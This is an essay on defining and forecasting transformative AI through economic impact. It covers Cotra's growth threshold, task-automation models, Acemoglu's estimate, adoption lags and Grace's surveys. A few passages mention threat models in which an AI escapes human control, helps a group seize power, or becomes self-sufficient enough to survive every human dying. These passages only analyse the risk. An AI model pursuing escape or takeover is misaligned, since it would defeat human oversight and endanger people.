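The drawback is that anyone who believes transformative AI has arrived can blame slow growth on slow adoption. A sceptic would have to show that the system fails at work where firms have good reason to use it, or that it costs too much to run. The word "profitable" is also ambiguous. If a law bans an AI from practising medicine, it's unclear whether medicine counts as a profitable use that people are passing up or as an unprofitable one.

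### Why Cotra chose growth, and what she forecast

Cotra told AXRP that she wanted to identify what matters about advanced AI without first deciding whether it would be one program or many, or whether it would have feelings. A collection of narrow systems therefore counts if it makes the economy grow ten times faster.

Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a definition that did not specify what the software does might be too vague to work with. Cotra agreed that it was not concrete, and said that for forecasting she pictured a single trained model, copied and used everywhere. Her benchmark was a "virtual human" that could do whatever a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a model would be enough to transform the economy, but that a somewhat less capable one might also do it.

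The report then estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model. It starts from the computing power of the human brain, for which Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 basic arithmetic operations a second. Artificial designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times as much. She used trends in machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train it, and her central estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations depending on the method. With the other methods included, her distribution covered about 22 orders of magnitude. Comparing this distribution with projections of computing costs and budgets, she put the median date at around 2050.

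Cotra pointed out that several specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could, which would make her date too late. A shortage of training data could make it too early.

Growth is also an odd marker for someone mainly concerned with catastrophe. An AI could help a small group seize power, or escape human control, while world output grew at its usual 3% a year. Even if growth were only 1% a year, the economy would be more than four times its present size after 150 years, and AI might by then have changed daily life beyond recognition. In neither case would the AI meet the definition unless it could also have raised growth to 20–30%.

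### How AI would speed up growth

Cotra's threshold would be unreachable if AI were like most machines. A firm gains less from giving each worker a second computer than it did from the first, because the number of workers limits what it can do with the equipment. A country can't manufacture more workers, but AI that could fully replace them would remove that limit. Factories could make more chips and robots to do the work of more people, and part of what those machines produced would pay for still more of them.

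The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when this happens. They divide human work into very small tasks ranked by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs for each. At any time there is a frontier of automation. People or machines can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. Total output is

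Y = A [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where A is general productivity, y(i) is the amount done of each task of complexity i, and Φ describes how tasks are spread across levels of complexity. The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh generally set it below 1, so that doing a great deal of one task can't compensate for neglecting the others.

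An invented example shows how their formula works. It fixes labour at one unit, σ at 0.5 and A at 1, and varies how many tasks machines can do and how much capital (here, machines) the economy has.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital | Output with 3 units | Output with 30 units | Output with 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
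| 50% | 2.25 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.0 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 301.0 |

A hundredfold increase in capital raises output by only a third when machines can do half the tasks, because people still have to do the other half, but it raises output about 75-fold when machines can do every task. Wages rise at first, as automation makes the economy more productive and labour stays scarce, but by the time machines can do 75% of tasks, the wage has fallen to less than half its peak. With three units of capital, there are by then enough machines to compete with people at the margin, even though a quarter of the tasks still need a person.

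Whether machines can ever do 100% of human tasks depends on whether those tasks have a maximum complexity. In the bounded case they do, as they would if the brain's computing power sets a limit, and a steadily advancing automation frontier eventually passes that maximum. Machines can then do every task, and wages collapse. In the unbounded case, there are always harder tasks left for people. Wages can rise forever if enough of the remaining tasks are very complex, but they eventually collapse if too few are.

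Korinek and Suh simulate both cases. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, complexity is unbounded and machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period, so output and wages keep rising at about the pace rich countries have seen over the past century. In their two AGI scenarios, complexity is bounded and full automation arrives within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is about ten times faster than under business as usual, especially in the five-year scenario. That is close to Cotra's figure, but Korinek and Suh assume the date of full automation, taking the range of dates from an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so their result isn't independent evidence that her threshold will be met.

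New occupations don't change the argument, because Korinek and Suh regard a new occupation as a new combination of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for instance, defines a goal, writes, reads, evaluates and decides whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. On this view, a machine that can do every small task can also do future jobs, provided it can combine the tasks.

Even full automation doesn't guarantee 25% growth. Once a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce, the yearly growth rate is roughly the share of output reinvested, times the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produced 60 cents of output a year, owners reinvested half of it and 5% of the machines wore out, the economy would grow by 25% a year. If the machines produced only 30 cents, it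 would grow by 10%.

Korinek and Suh find that factors in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, may also hold growth back until the economy stagnates and wages collapse. If machines also automate innovation, productivity rises too, and with enough automation growth can accelerate without limit. However, growth may not require machines to take over every job. Restrepo (2025) separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. In his analysis, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Growth is then driven by the expansion of computing power.

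Economic theory has done little to narrow disagreement about how much AI would raise growth. In a podcast interview with Cotra, 80,000 Hours gives estimates ranging from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to a peak of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra thinks each side relies on a different stretch of history. Those who expect little change point out that growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year for over a century, even with the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect explosive growth look back over thousands of years, during which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year as more people had more ideas, which in turn made it possible to feed more people. They argue that AIs able to make more AIs would restart that loop.

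Cotra says she leans toward the second view. The long record shows that growth isn't fixed at 2%, but estimates of output thousands of years ago are very rough, and the loop needs machines that can do the physical work as well as the thinking.

### Other thresholds for economic impact

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has called world economic growth of 10% a year a better benchmark than an AI company's own announcement that it has reached AGI. At that rate the economy doubles in about seven years. His threshold is less than half of Cotra's, but it can be harder to meet because it requires measured growth, and a system that nobody uses doesn't add to growth.

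Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also uses the term "transformative AI" but defines it by jobs. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Under his definition, AI becomes transformative when it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In the invented economy used to compare weights for Nilsson's test, the AI that could replace programmers and paralegals would fall short of Mann's threshold, at 43% of wages, while one that could replace programmers and shop assistants would meet it, at 64%.

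An AI could meet Mann's threshold and fall far short of Cotra's. Suppose every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, and machines take over half of the work. The displaced workers can move to the other half, so output can double, but only once. Spread over 20 years, the doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. The effect then ends unless machines learn to do more.

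Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, who study the governance of AI, classify AI's effects on society by how broad and how hard to reverse they are. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it permanently changes one area such as warfare, "transformative" if it changes most of life as electricity did, and "radically transformative" if it causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky and Cotra use "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", so forecasts of "transformative AI" can be about very different events.

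### Cotra's milestones since 2020

Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040 in a 2022 update. By January 2026 she was proposing other milestones. She now tries to avoid the term "AGI", which she thinks people have watered down. She told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel where around seven of ten speakers expected AGI by 2030, defined as AI that can do everything humans can. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the tension, some replied that we more or less have AGI already.

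She replaces it with "self-sufficient AI", which she defines as AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. This milestone relates more directly to the risk she studies, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon lose its power supply.

Cotra also changed her treatment of deployment. Her 2020 definition assumed that people would use the software wherever it was profitable, whereas self-sufficiency requires AIs and robots to already be in place throughout the supply chain. She considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. This is a much stronger claim about adoption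 than her 2020 definition needed.

In the same month Cotra gave probabilities for three extreme milestones by the end of 2026:

- **Near-full automation of AI research, 10%.** If the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25%.
- **AI that dominates top human experts, 5%.** In any field, it achieves ambitious long-term goals better than the world's leading expert, for a similar amount of time and money.
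- **Self-sufficient AI, 2.5%.**

None of these refers to economic growth. She did track one economic figure, the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, which she had expected to reach about $17 billion in December 2025. It reached about $30.5 billion, though she suspects that the survey she used had understated the starting point. Even $30.5 billion is only about 0.03% of world output. Over the same year, she had been too optimistic about most of the benchmarks.

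Within weeks, Cotra thought her software forecasts were too cautious. By then she worked at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete about half the time, based on how long they take people. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she explains that she had expected the figure to be 24 hours at the end of 2026, but a model released in February was already at about 12, with a very wide margin of error. She raised her guess to over 100 hours. She kept her 10% estimate for automating AI research, because research also takes judgement and creativity, and she thought AI was still behind human researchers in both.

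Later in 2026, Planned Obsolescence set out a scale based on how much output a sector would lose without people. Today that loss is 100% in every major sector, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything, "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Cotra expected the production of chips, power plants and robots to follow.

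The scale shows more clearly than a growth rate where machines still depend on people, but it is harder to observe. National statisticians already measure growth, but no company will dismiss all its researchers to test whether AI can carry on without them. Cotra concedes that it will be hard to tell when AI research first reaches adequacy.

Cotra still cares about growth, and told 80,000 Hours that there is a good chance the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. But her dated forecasts are now about what AI can do without people. In that interview she expected that by the early 2030s AI would beat every expert at remote work, and thought such systems might be running much of their own physical production a year or two later.

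Cotra meets the most resistance on the physical part. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, she says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI progress would supply. Lee thinks their hands, durability and repair costs are also far from adequate, and that it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots. He bases that estimate partly on delivery robots he saw working well at a university six years earlier. They still aren't everywhere, although he knows of no major breakthrough they needed.

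## Why economic impact trails capability

The delivery robots that Lee saw are a small example of a common delay. Inventions usually work for years before they change how much an economy produces, so economic impact is a lagging indicator of capability. An impact-based definition dates AGI to the end of this delay, and much of what happens during it has little to do with the machine.

### From a working system to a line in the statistics

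Suppose a company releases a model that can do everything a paralegal does, for less than a paralegal's salary. The occupation counts toward Nilsson's test from that day, even though the model has not yet had any economic impact.

Law firms can't do much with a model on its own, so a software company first has to build a product that reads court filings, keeps each client's documents separate and records what it has done. Firms then have to reorganise. A firm that bills by the hour will lose income when a day's research takes a minute, unless it changes how it charges, and its partners have to decide who checks the system's work. Regulators may require a lawyer to read every document before filing it. If the system misses a deadline and the client loses the case, somebody has to pay, and insurers will want to know who before they cover the firm.

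Even when every law firm uses an AI product that speeds up paperwork, judges can hear only so many cases a year. The faster paperwork may then lengthen the queue for hearings without settling many more disputes. Hearing a case is a bottleneck task, one that machines can't yet do and that limits the output of the rest of the legal process.

Official statistics add a further delay. They come out months after the period they cover, and they can show a fall in price as a fall in output. If clients pay half as much for the same legal advice, total legal fees fall, and statisticians will record output as unchanged only if they recognize that the price fell and the quality didn't.

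These delays overlap, so the total delay is shorter than their sum. AI may also shorten some of them much more than others. A capable model could write most of the software for its own product, but it can't pass a law or make a judge available sooner.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list much the same obstacles: building useful products, training the workforce, changing organisations, and establishing laws and norms. They expect overcoming these obstacles to take decades, because it did for electricity, computing and the internet.

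### Electricity in American factories

Electricity is the standard example of this lag, largely because of the economic historian Paul David (1990). According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within a couple of years. But David reports that in 1899 electricity lit only 3% of American homes (8% in cities), and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines. Steam engines still supplied around 80%, according to Devine (1983). Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% in 1929, some 45 years after its first use in a factory.

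Factory layout explains much of the wait. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and switch off whatever they weren't using. These changes usually required a new factory, and anyone with a working steam plant had a good reason to put off building one.

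Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major branches of American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s, about 40 years after factories began using electric motors.

A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in roughly the position of the factory owner who switched to electric power but kept the shaft. The comparison holds for the need to reorganise, but electrification's 40-year delay is a poor forecast for AI. Part of that delay came from the slow building of power stations and wiring, whereas a company can offer a new model to everyone with an internet connection on the day it is ready.

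### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth had slowed in the early 1970s and did not pick up until the mid-1990s, although firms were buying computers throughout. David applied Solow's remark to 1900, when an observer could have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics!"

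Economists offered three explanations for Solow's paradox. People may have expected too much of computers, statistics may have missed their benefits, and firms may have needed time to learn how to use them. These explanations are compatible, because a slow changeover to a new technology will disappoint people who expected quick results and produce new kinds of output that statisticians are bad at measuring.

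Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how learning and mismeasurement interact. To use a new technology well, firms invest in new procedures, staff training and the like, which the national accounts often miss. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who make goods worth $10 million a year. If it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI, recorded output falls to $9 million. Recorded productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers were making something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new methods raise output to $11 million. Recorded productivity rises by 22%, but the real improvement over the original methods is 10%. Recorded productivity therefore dips and then climbs steeply, roughly in the shape of a J.

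Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for the hidden investment that goes with computer hardware and software, and estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. Their adjustment depends on a model because nobody records this investment directly. If their estimate is right, the error in the official figures is large but built up slowly. Spread over 40 years, it would be less than 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. An error of that size could hide the early effects of AI, but not the 20–30% annual growth in Cotra's threshold.

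Nvidia designs AI chips in the United States and has other companies make them. An August 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the statistics also miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the US, which makes US growth look about 0.3 percentage points lower than it is. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, nearly as much as the American economy normally grows in a year.

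### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by only 0.66% over ten years comes from a short calculation based on Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, the gain to the whole economy from small improvements is approximately the sum of each activity's gain multiplied by its share of the economy. If bakeries make up 1% of the economy and become 10% more efficient, the economy gains about 0.1%.

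Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this to tasks:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu explained his numbers in Fortune (2024). He thinks AI can meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade, and he takes the average gain from existing studies of generative AI tools, which is about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.64% over the decade, or 0.66% with his unrounded figures, which is roughly 0.06% a year.

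Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the studies mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, the right decision depends on context and there may be no clear measure of success to learn from. In his April 2024 draft, allowing for hard tasks lowered the headline figure from 0.71% to below 0.55%.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stressed how small Acemoglu's estimate is. Cowen would have found an increase of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, but Acemoglu meant 0.71% over the whole decade. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, about ten times his figure.

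When two estimates of this kind differ by a factor of ten, the difference comes almost entirely from their inputs, because the theorem should be accurate for changes as small as Acemoglu's. His 14% reflects the AI tools that firms had when the studies took place, and his 4.6% is a judgement about what firms will find worth using in the next ten years. Someone who expects AI to take over half of all tasks in that time could accept the theorem and his reasoning and still reject the forecast.

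His calculation also leaves out some ways AI could raise productivity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through the four channels he himself distinguishes: AI can take over more tasks, make people better at the tasks they keep, improve machines at work they already do, and create new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two.

Ignoring later improvements in the machines may be a serious mistake. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out that a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch saves almost nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They put the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more across the sectors they studied. A gap of 3% a year grows to 34% in ten years, which a measurement taken soon after the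 switch would miss.

### Bottleneck tasks

Hulten's theorem is less useful if AI takes over a large share of work, because the remaining work then becomes more important. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes how this has already happened. Factories and farms have become far more productive, but cheap televisions and food are poor substitutes for healthcare and education. Those services remained labour-intensive, their relative prices rose, and they now take a larger share of people's income. This pattern, which economists call the Baumol effect, slows overall growth because a rising share of spending goes to the sectors where productivity improves least.

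A simple case of Korinek and Suh's model shows how much depends on where displaced workers go. AI will be able to do half of the tasks but not the other half, and total output Y is the harmonic mean of the two, which is their formula with σ at 0.5:

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/a + ½ × 1/b)

Here a is the amount done of each task in the AI half, and b is the amount for each task in the other half. At first people do everything, and a, b and output Y all equal 1. AI then takes over its half and can do as much of it as anyone wants. As a grows without limit, 1/a shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2b.

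If the people in the other half carry on as before, b stays at 1 and output doubles. If all the workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the other half, that half has twice as many people, so b rises to 2 and output quadruples. Output can't rise any further after that, however much more AI does.

Even the quadrupling, spread over 20 years, is growth of only 7.2% a year, far below 20–30%, although AI is doing half of all the work at no cost. Varying the share of tasks that AI can do shows how much larger that share would have to be to reach 20–30%.

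| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Output if other workers stay put | Growth per year over 20 years | Output if all freed workers move | Growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% | 4 | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2% | 16 | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 12.2% | 100 | 25.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 25.9% | 10,000 | 58.5% |

For growth to stay at 20% a year for 20 years, AI would have to take over about 84% of tasks if every displaced worker moved to other work, and about 97% if none did. The real share would fall somewhere in between, because some workers would change jobs, but retraining from programmer to nurse, for example, takes time.

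The choice of 20 years matters a great deal, though. If AI took over half the tasks in five years and everyone moved at once, the same quadrupling would mean growth of 32% a year for five years, which would then stop. So slow adoption and bottlenecks each hold growth down, and the low figures in the top row depend on both.

The harmonic mean is also an assumption. If people could easily make do with more of what AI produces and less of everything else, the limits would be much looser. Jones and Tonetti, like Korinek and Suh, assume that people can't. They call tasks "weak links", because total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by this logic unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer if nobody changed jobs.

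Jones and Tonetti also allow automation to produce new ideas, which make more automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being useful. In either case, growth cannot explode until machines have taken over the last weak links.

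Research has weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Another economist, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If each drug candidate needs years of trials, an AI might propose candidates a thousand times faster than a chemist and still bring few more drugs to patients.

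### Impact without general intelligence

A technology can also have a large economic effect without general intelligence, as electric motors did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, with machines, workers and everything else still improving as they did. Their figures are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". Even if the true share is much lower, narrow machines produced a great deal of growth over those seven decades.

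Investment can raise output before anyone uses what is being built. In a $30 trillion economy, an extra $300 billion spent on data centres adds 1% to output in the year of construction, minus the value of any imports. It adds the same amount even if the models turn out to be useless. The Nvidia correction has the same problem. Adding the missing income would raise recorded growth, but that income comes from selling chips, and buyers order chips because of what they hope AI will do.

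Layoffs are harder to interpret. In early 2026 Jack Dorsey announced that his payments company, Block, would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) notes that Block was not the first company to give this reason. But a company could also give it after hiring too many people, or to impress investors. Finding out whether AI was responsible would require checking whether AI now does the work of the people who left. Even if it does, the cuts might be due to good coding and customer-service tools, which need not be AGI.

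### Is AGI a milestone?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that impact comes late and also that no single level of capability will have sudden effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and it helped to end a war within days. They expect AGI's arrival to be less obvious and its effects to be slower.

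In "AGI is not a milestone," Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call OpenAI's charter definition potentially very useful for people interested in AI's effects, because AI that met it would certainly matter. But they say it describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. They give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes experiments on people. Society won't let an AI run such experiments on a large scale by itself, so no AI could do the whole job, however capable it was. They also think a laboratory can't imitate the messy conditions of real work well enough to show what a system could do elsewhere, so people would find out that a system had met the definition only after putting it to work almost everywhere.

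The medical example is weaker than the point about laboratories, because a feasibility test such as Nilsson's can set legal limits aside. How well a trial can predict a system's performance on the job is a practical question, and the answer may be quite different for a paralegal and a surgeon.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timeline, raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI "in an ivory tower". If AI has to learn many jobs by doing them, companies will have to deploy it widely before it becomes fully capable. Capability and impact would then rise together, with a smaller gap between them than there was for electricity.

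The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a sufficiently capable AI would be a worker, not a tool like past technologies. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy institute, describes the idea of a "drop-in remote worker". Such a system would join a company as a new employee does, with an email account, a manager and a list of tasks. The company wouldn't need to redesign anything, since it already knows how to employ remote workers. Unlike an electric motor, the system could also speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, training the staff and answering the regulator's questions.

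Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents could bypass the need for careful evaluation and integration. In 2025 they pointed out that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, which seems an easy job for a person. They thought agents could handle tasks where mistakes do little harm, but not independent work in the real world. Their description was fair, but it was of systems that couldn't do a whole job, and the reply concerns systems that can. This part of their case is also the most likely to go out of date, because the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has grown quickly.

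The argument about caution holds up better. An employer who hires a paralegal knows roughly what mistakes paralegals make, and one paralegal's bad mistake rarely spreads to a thousand others. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, so a careful firm would want a long trial. Caution alone is a reason to expect a delay of months or a few years. The argument for a delay of decades also depends on slower changes in law and organisation holding AI back.

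Much of the dispute is about whether AI will help drive its own adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes them as rejecting "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". If they are right, people will do all the work of adoption, and history is a good guide to how long that takes. History may be of little use, however, if AI does much of that work.

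Matthew Barnett estimated for Epoch AI that using drop-in remote workers to automate all remote work would double the size of the economy on the most conservative assumptions, and make it more than ten times as large on the optimistic ones, which he considers more likely. The estimates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how well remote work can substitute for in-person work. Barnett thinks it substitutes easily, but economists have observed only fairly small shifts between the two, and drop-in workers could increase the supply of remote labour a thousandfold. Employers might replace some travelling salespeople with video calls, then find that nothing remote can replace a plumber.

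Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, respects Jones's work but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor attributes the difference to automation coming earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Sufficiently general AI would take over the weak links too, and once no tasks were left for people, there would be no human bottlenecks. Jones's own model also produces explosive growth at that point, so the two disagree mainly about when machines will do the last tasks and how many of those tasks will require physical work.

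Economists with different intuitions about AI can use the same model if they don't assume a particular pace of AI progress. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at Anthropic, gives modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Growth normally varies by more than that from year to year, so it would be hard to tell from GDP alone whether this scenario was happening.

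### The cost of a late signal

Suppose a government waits to reform unemployment insurance until AI has clearly changed the economy. A system that can do a third of office jobs appears in year 0. Firms take five years to adopt it widely, a clear break appears in the statistics a year later, and parliament takes two more years to pass a law. The new insurance starts in year 8, although people began losing their jobs in year 2. By then, a student who chose a degree in year 0 has spent several years training for work that employers no longer need, and developers have had eight years to improve the AI.

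Economic statistics may give no warning of some risks. Charles Jones points out that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its harms. A car needs all its parts to run, so one broken part is enough to stop it. Similarly, a superhuman AI programmer might add little to GDP while people still had to do most other work, but it could help an attacker break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

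Acting early has drawbacks too. A government that retrains half a million people for a disruption that never comes wastes their time and its own money. Narayanan and Kapoor warn businesses against rushing to adopt half-finished products, and they want policymakers to concentrate on helping AI spread safely and productively. But even they don't recommend waiting for economic effects before judging what AI can do. They admit they could be wrong about whether AI can rapidly improve itself, and they want systems that would give early warning if it starts to.

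Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues for preparing before anyone is certain. He recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing nuclear power as "moonshine" in 1933, only a few years before Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that it could lead to a bomb. Korinek recommends testing policies against several scenarios for AI and regularly updating the forecasts, using four kinds of indicator that he proposes.

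Research breakthroughs are the most direct, but the combined effect of many small advances is hard to judge. His example from 2024 is a pair of Google DeepMind systems that solved mathematics problems at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gives most weight to advances that automate AI research itself, because they could make later progress faster. One early sign was an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task 56% faster.

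Product releases show what people outside the laboratories can use. Korinek follows new products' benchmark scores and also tries the products in his own research, because he thinks nothing replaces first-hand experience. Someone who uses AI every week for a job they know well will quickly notice when it stops needing corrections, though one person's impression is weak evidence about other occupations.

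Deployment comes later, but people can observe it in their own field long before it affects GDP. Korinek found that doctoral students and assistant professors in economics used generative AI heavily while older colleagues lagged behind, and he often learned about new abilities by watching younger colleagues use it. Tracking deployment across the economy requires surveys of many sectors. Those surveys measure adoption, so they are subject to some of the delays that affect output, but they can show deployment before firms become more productive.

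Financial markets are the only one of the four that reflects expectations about the future. If investors expect AGI, they should put more money into AI companies and bid up the shares of firms that stand to benefit. Interest rates may also rise, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, while companies want to borrow more to invest. Korinek warns that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts. Share prices can rise just because investors expect other investors to expect AGI. Interest rates also respond to inflation and government borrowing, so a rise would be easy to explain without AI.

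## Grace's surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts asks AI researchers directly what they expect from AI, which share prices and interest rates show only indirectly. She has run her Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly identical questions each time. In the latest wave, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation rather than every task, the date was 2098.

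### Every task or every occupation

The first milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace tells respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and adds, "Think feasibility, not adoption." She also asks them to assume science continues without a major negative disruption.

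The second is full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation is reached when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". The same instructions about juries and feasibility apply, but this question does not mention disruption to science.

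Grace adapted HLMI from a less demanding definition that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace changed "most" to "all", required machines to outperform people and added a condition on cost. Her team expected these changes to lead respondents to predict later dates.

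Both of Grace's milestones cover 100% of human work, so a single task or occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay them. They don't provide a date for a lower threshold, such as half of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

### Who answers, and how Grace combines the answers

Grace invites everyone she can contact who published at certain leading AI venues in the previous year.

| Wave | Venues | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
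|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Two machine-learning conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | The same two | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Those two and four more | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | The same six | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The figures for the last wave come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which reported the results when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Grace's team removed people they had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 of the responses.

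A low response rate matters most if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace says she tries to reduce this risk by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation (in 2023 it was "the future of AI progress"), paying respondents about $50, and sending everyone else several reminders. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. She also compared respondents with people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part. In 2023 these researchers expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so a perfectly balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

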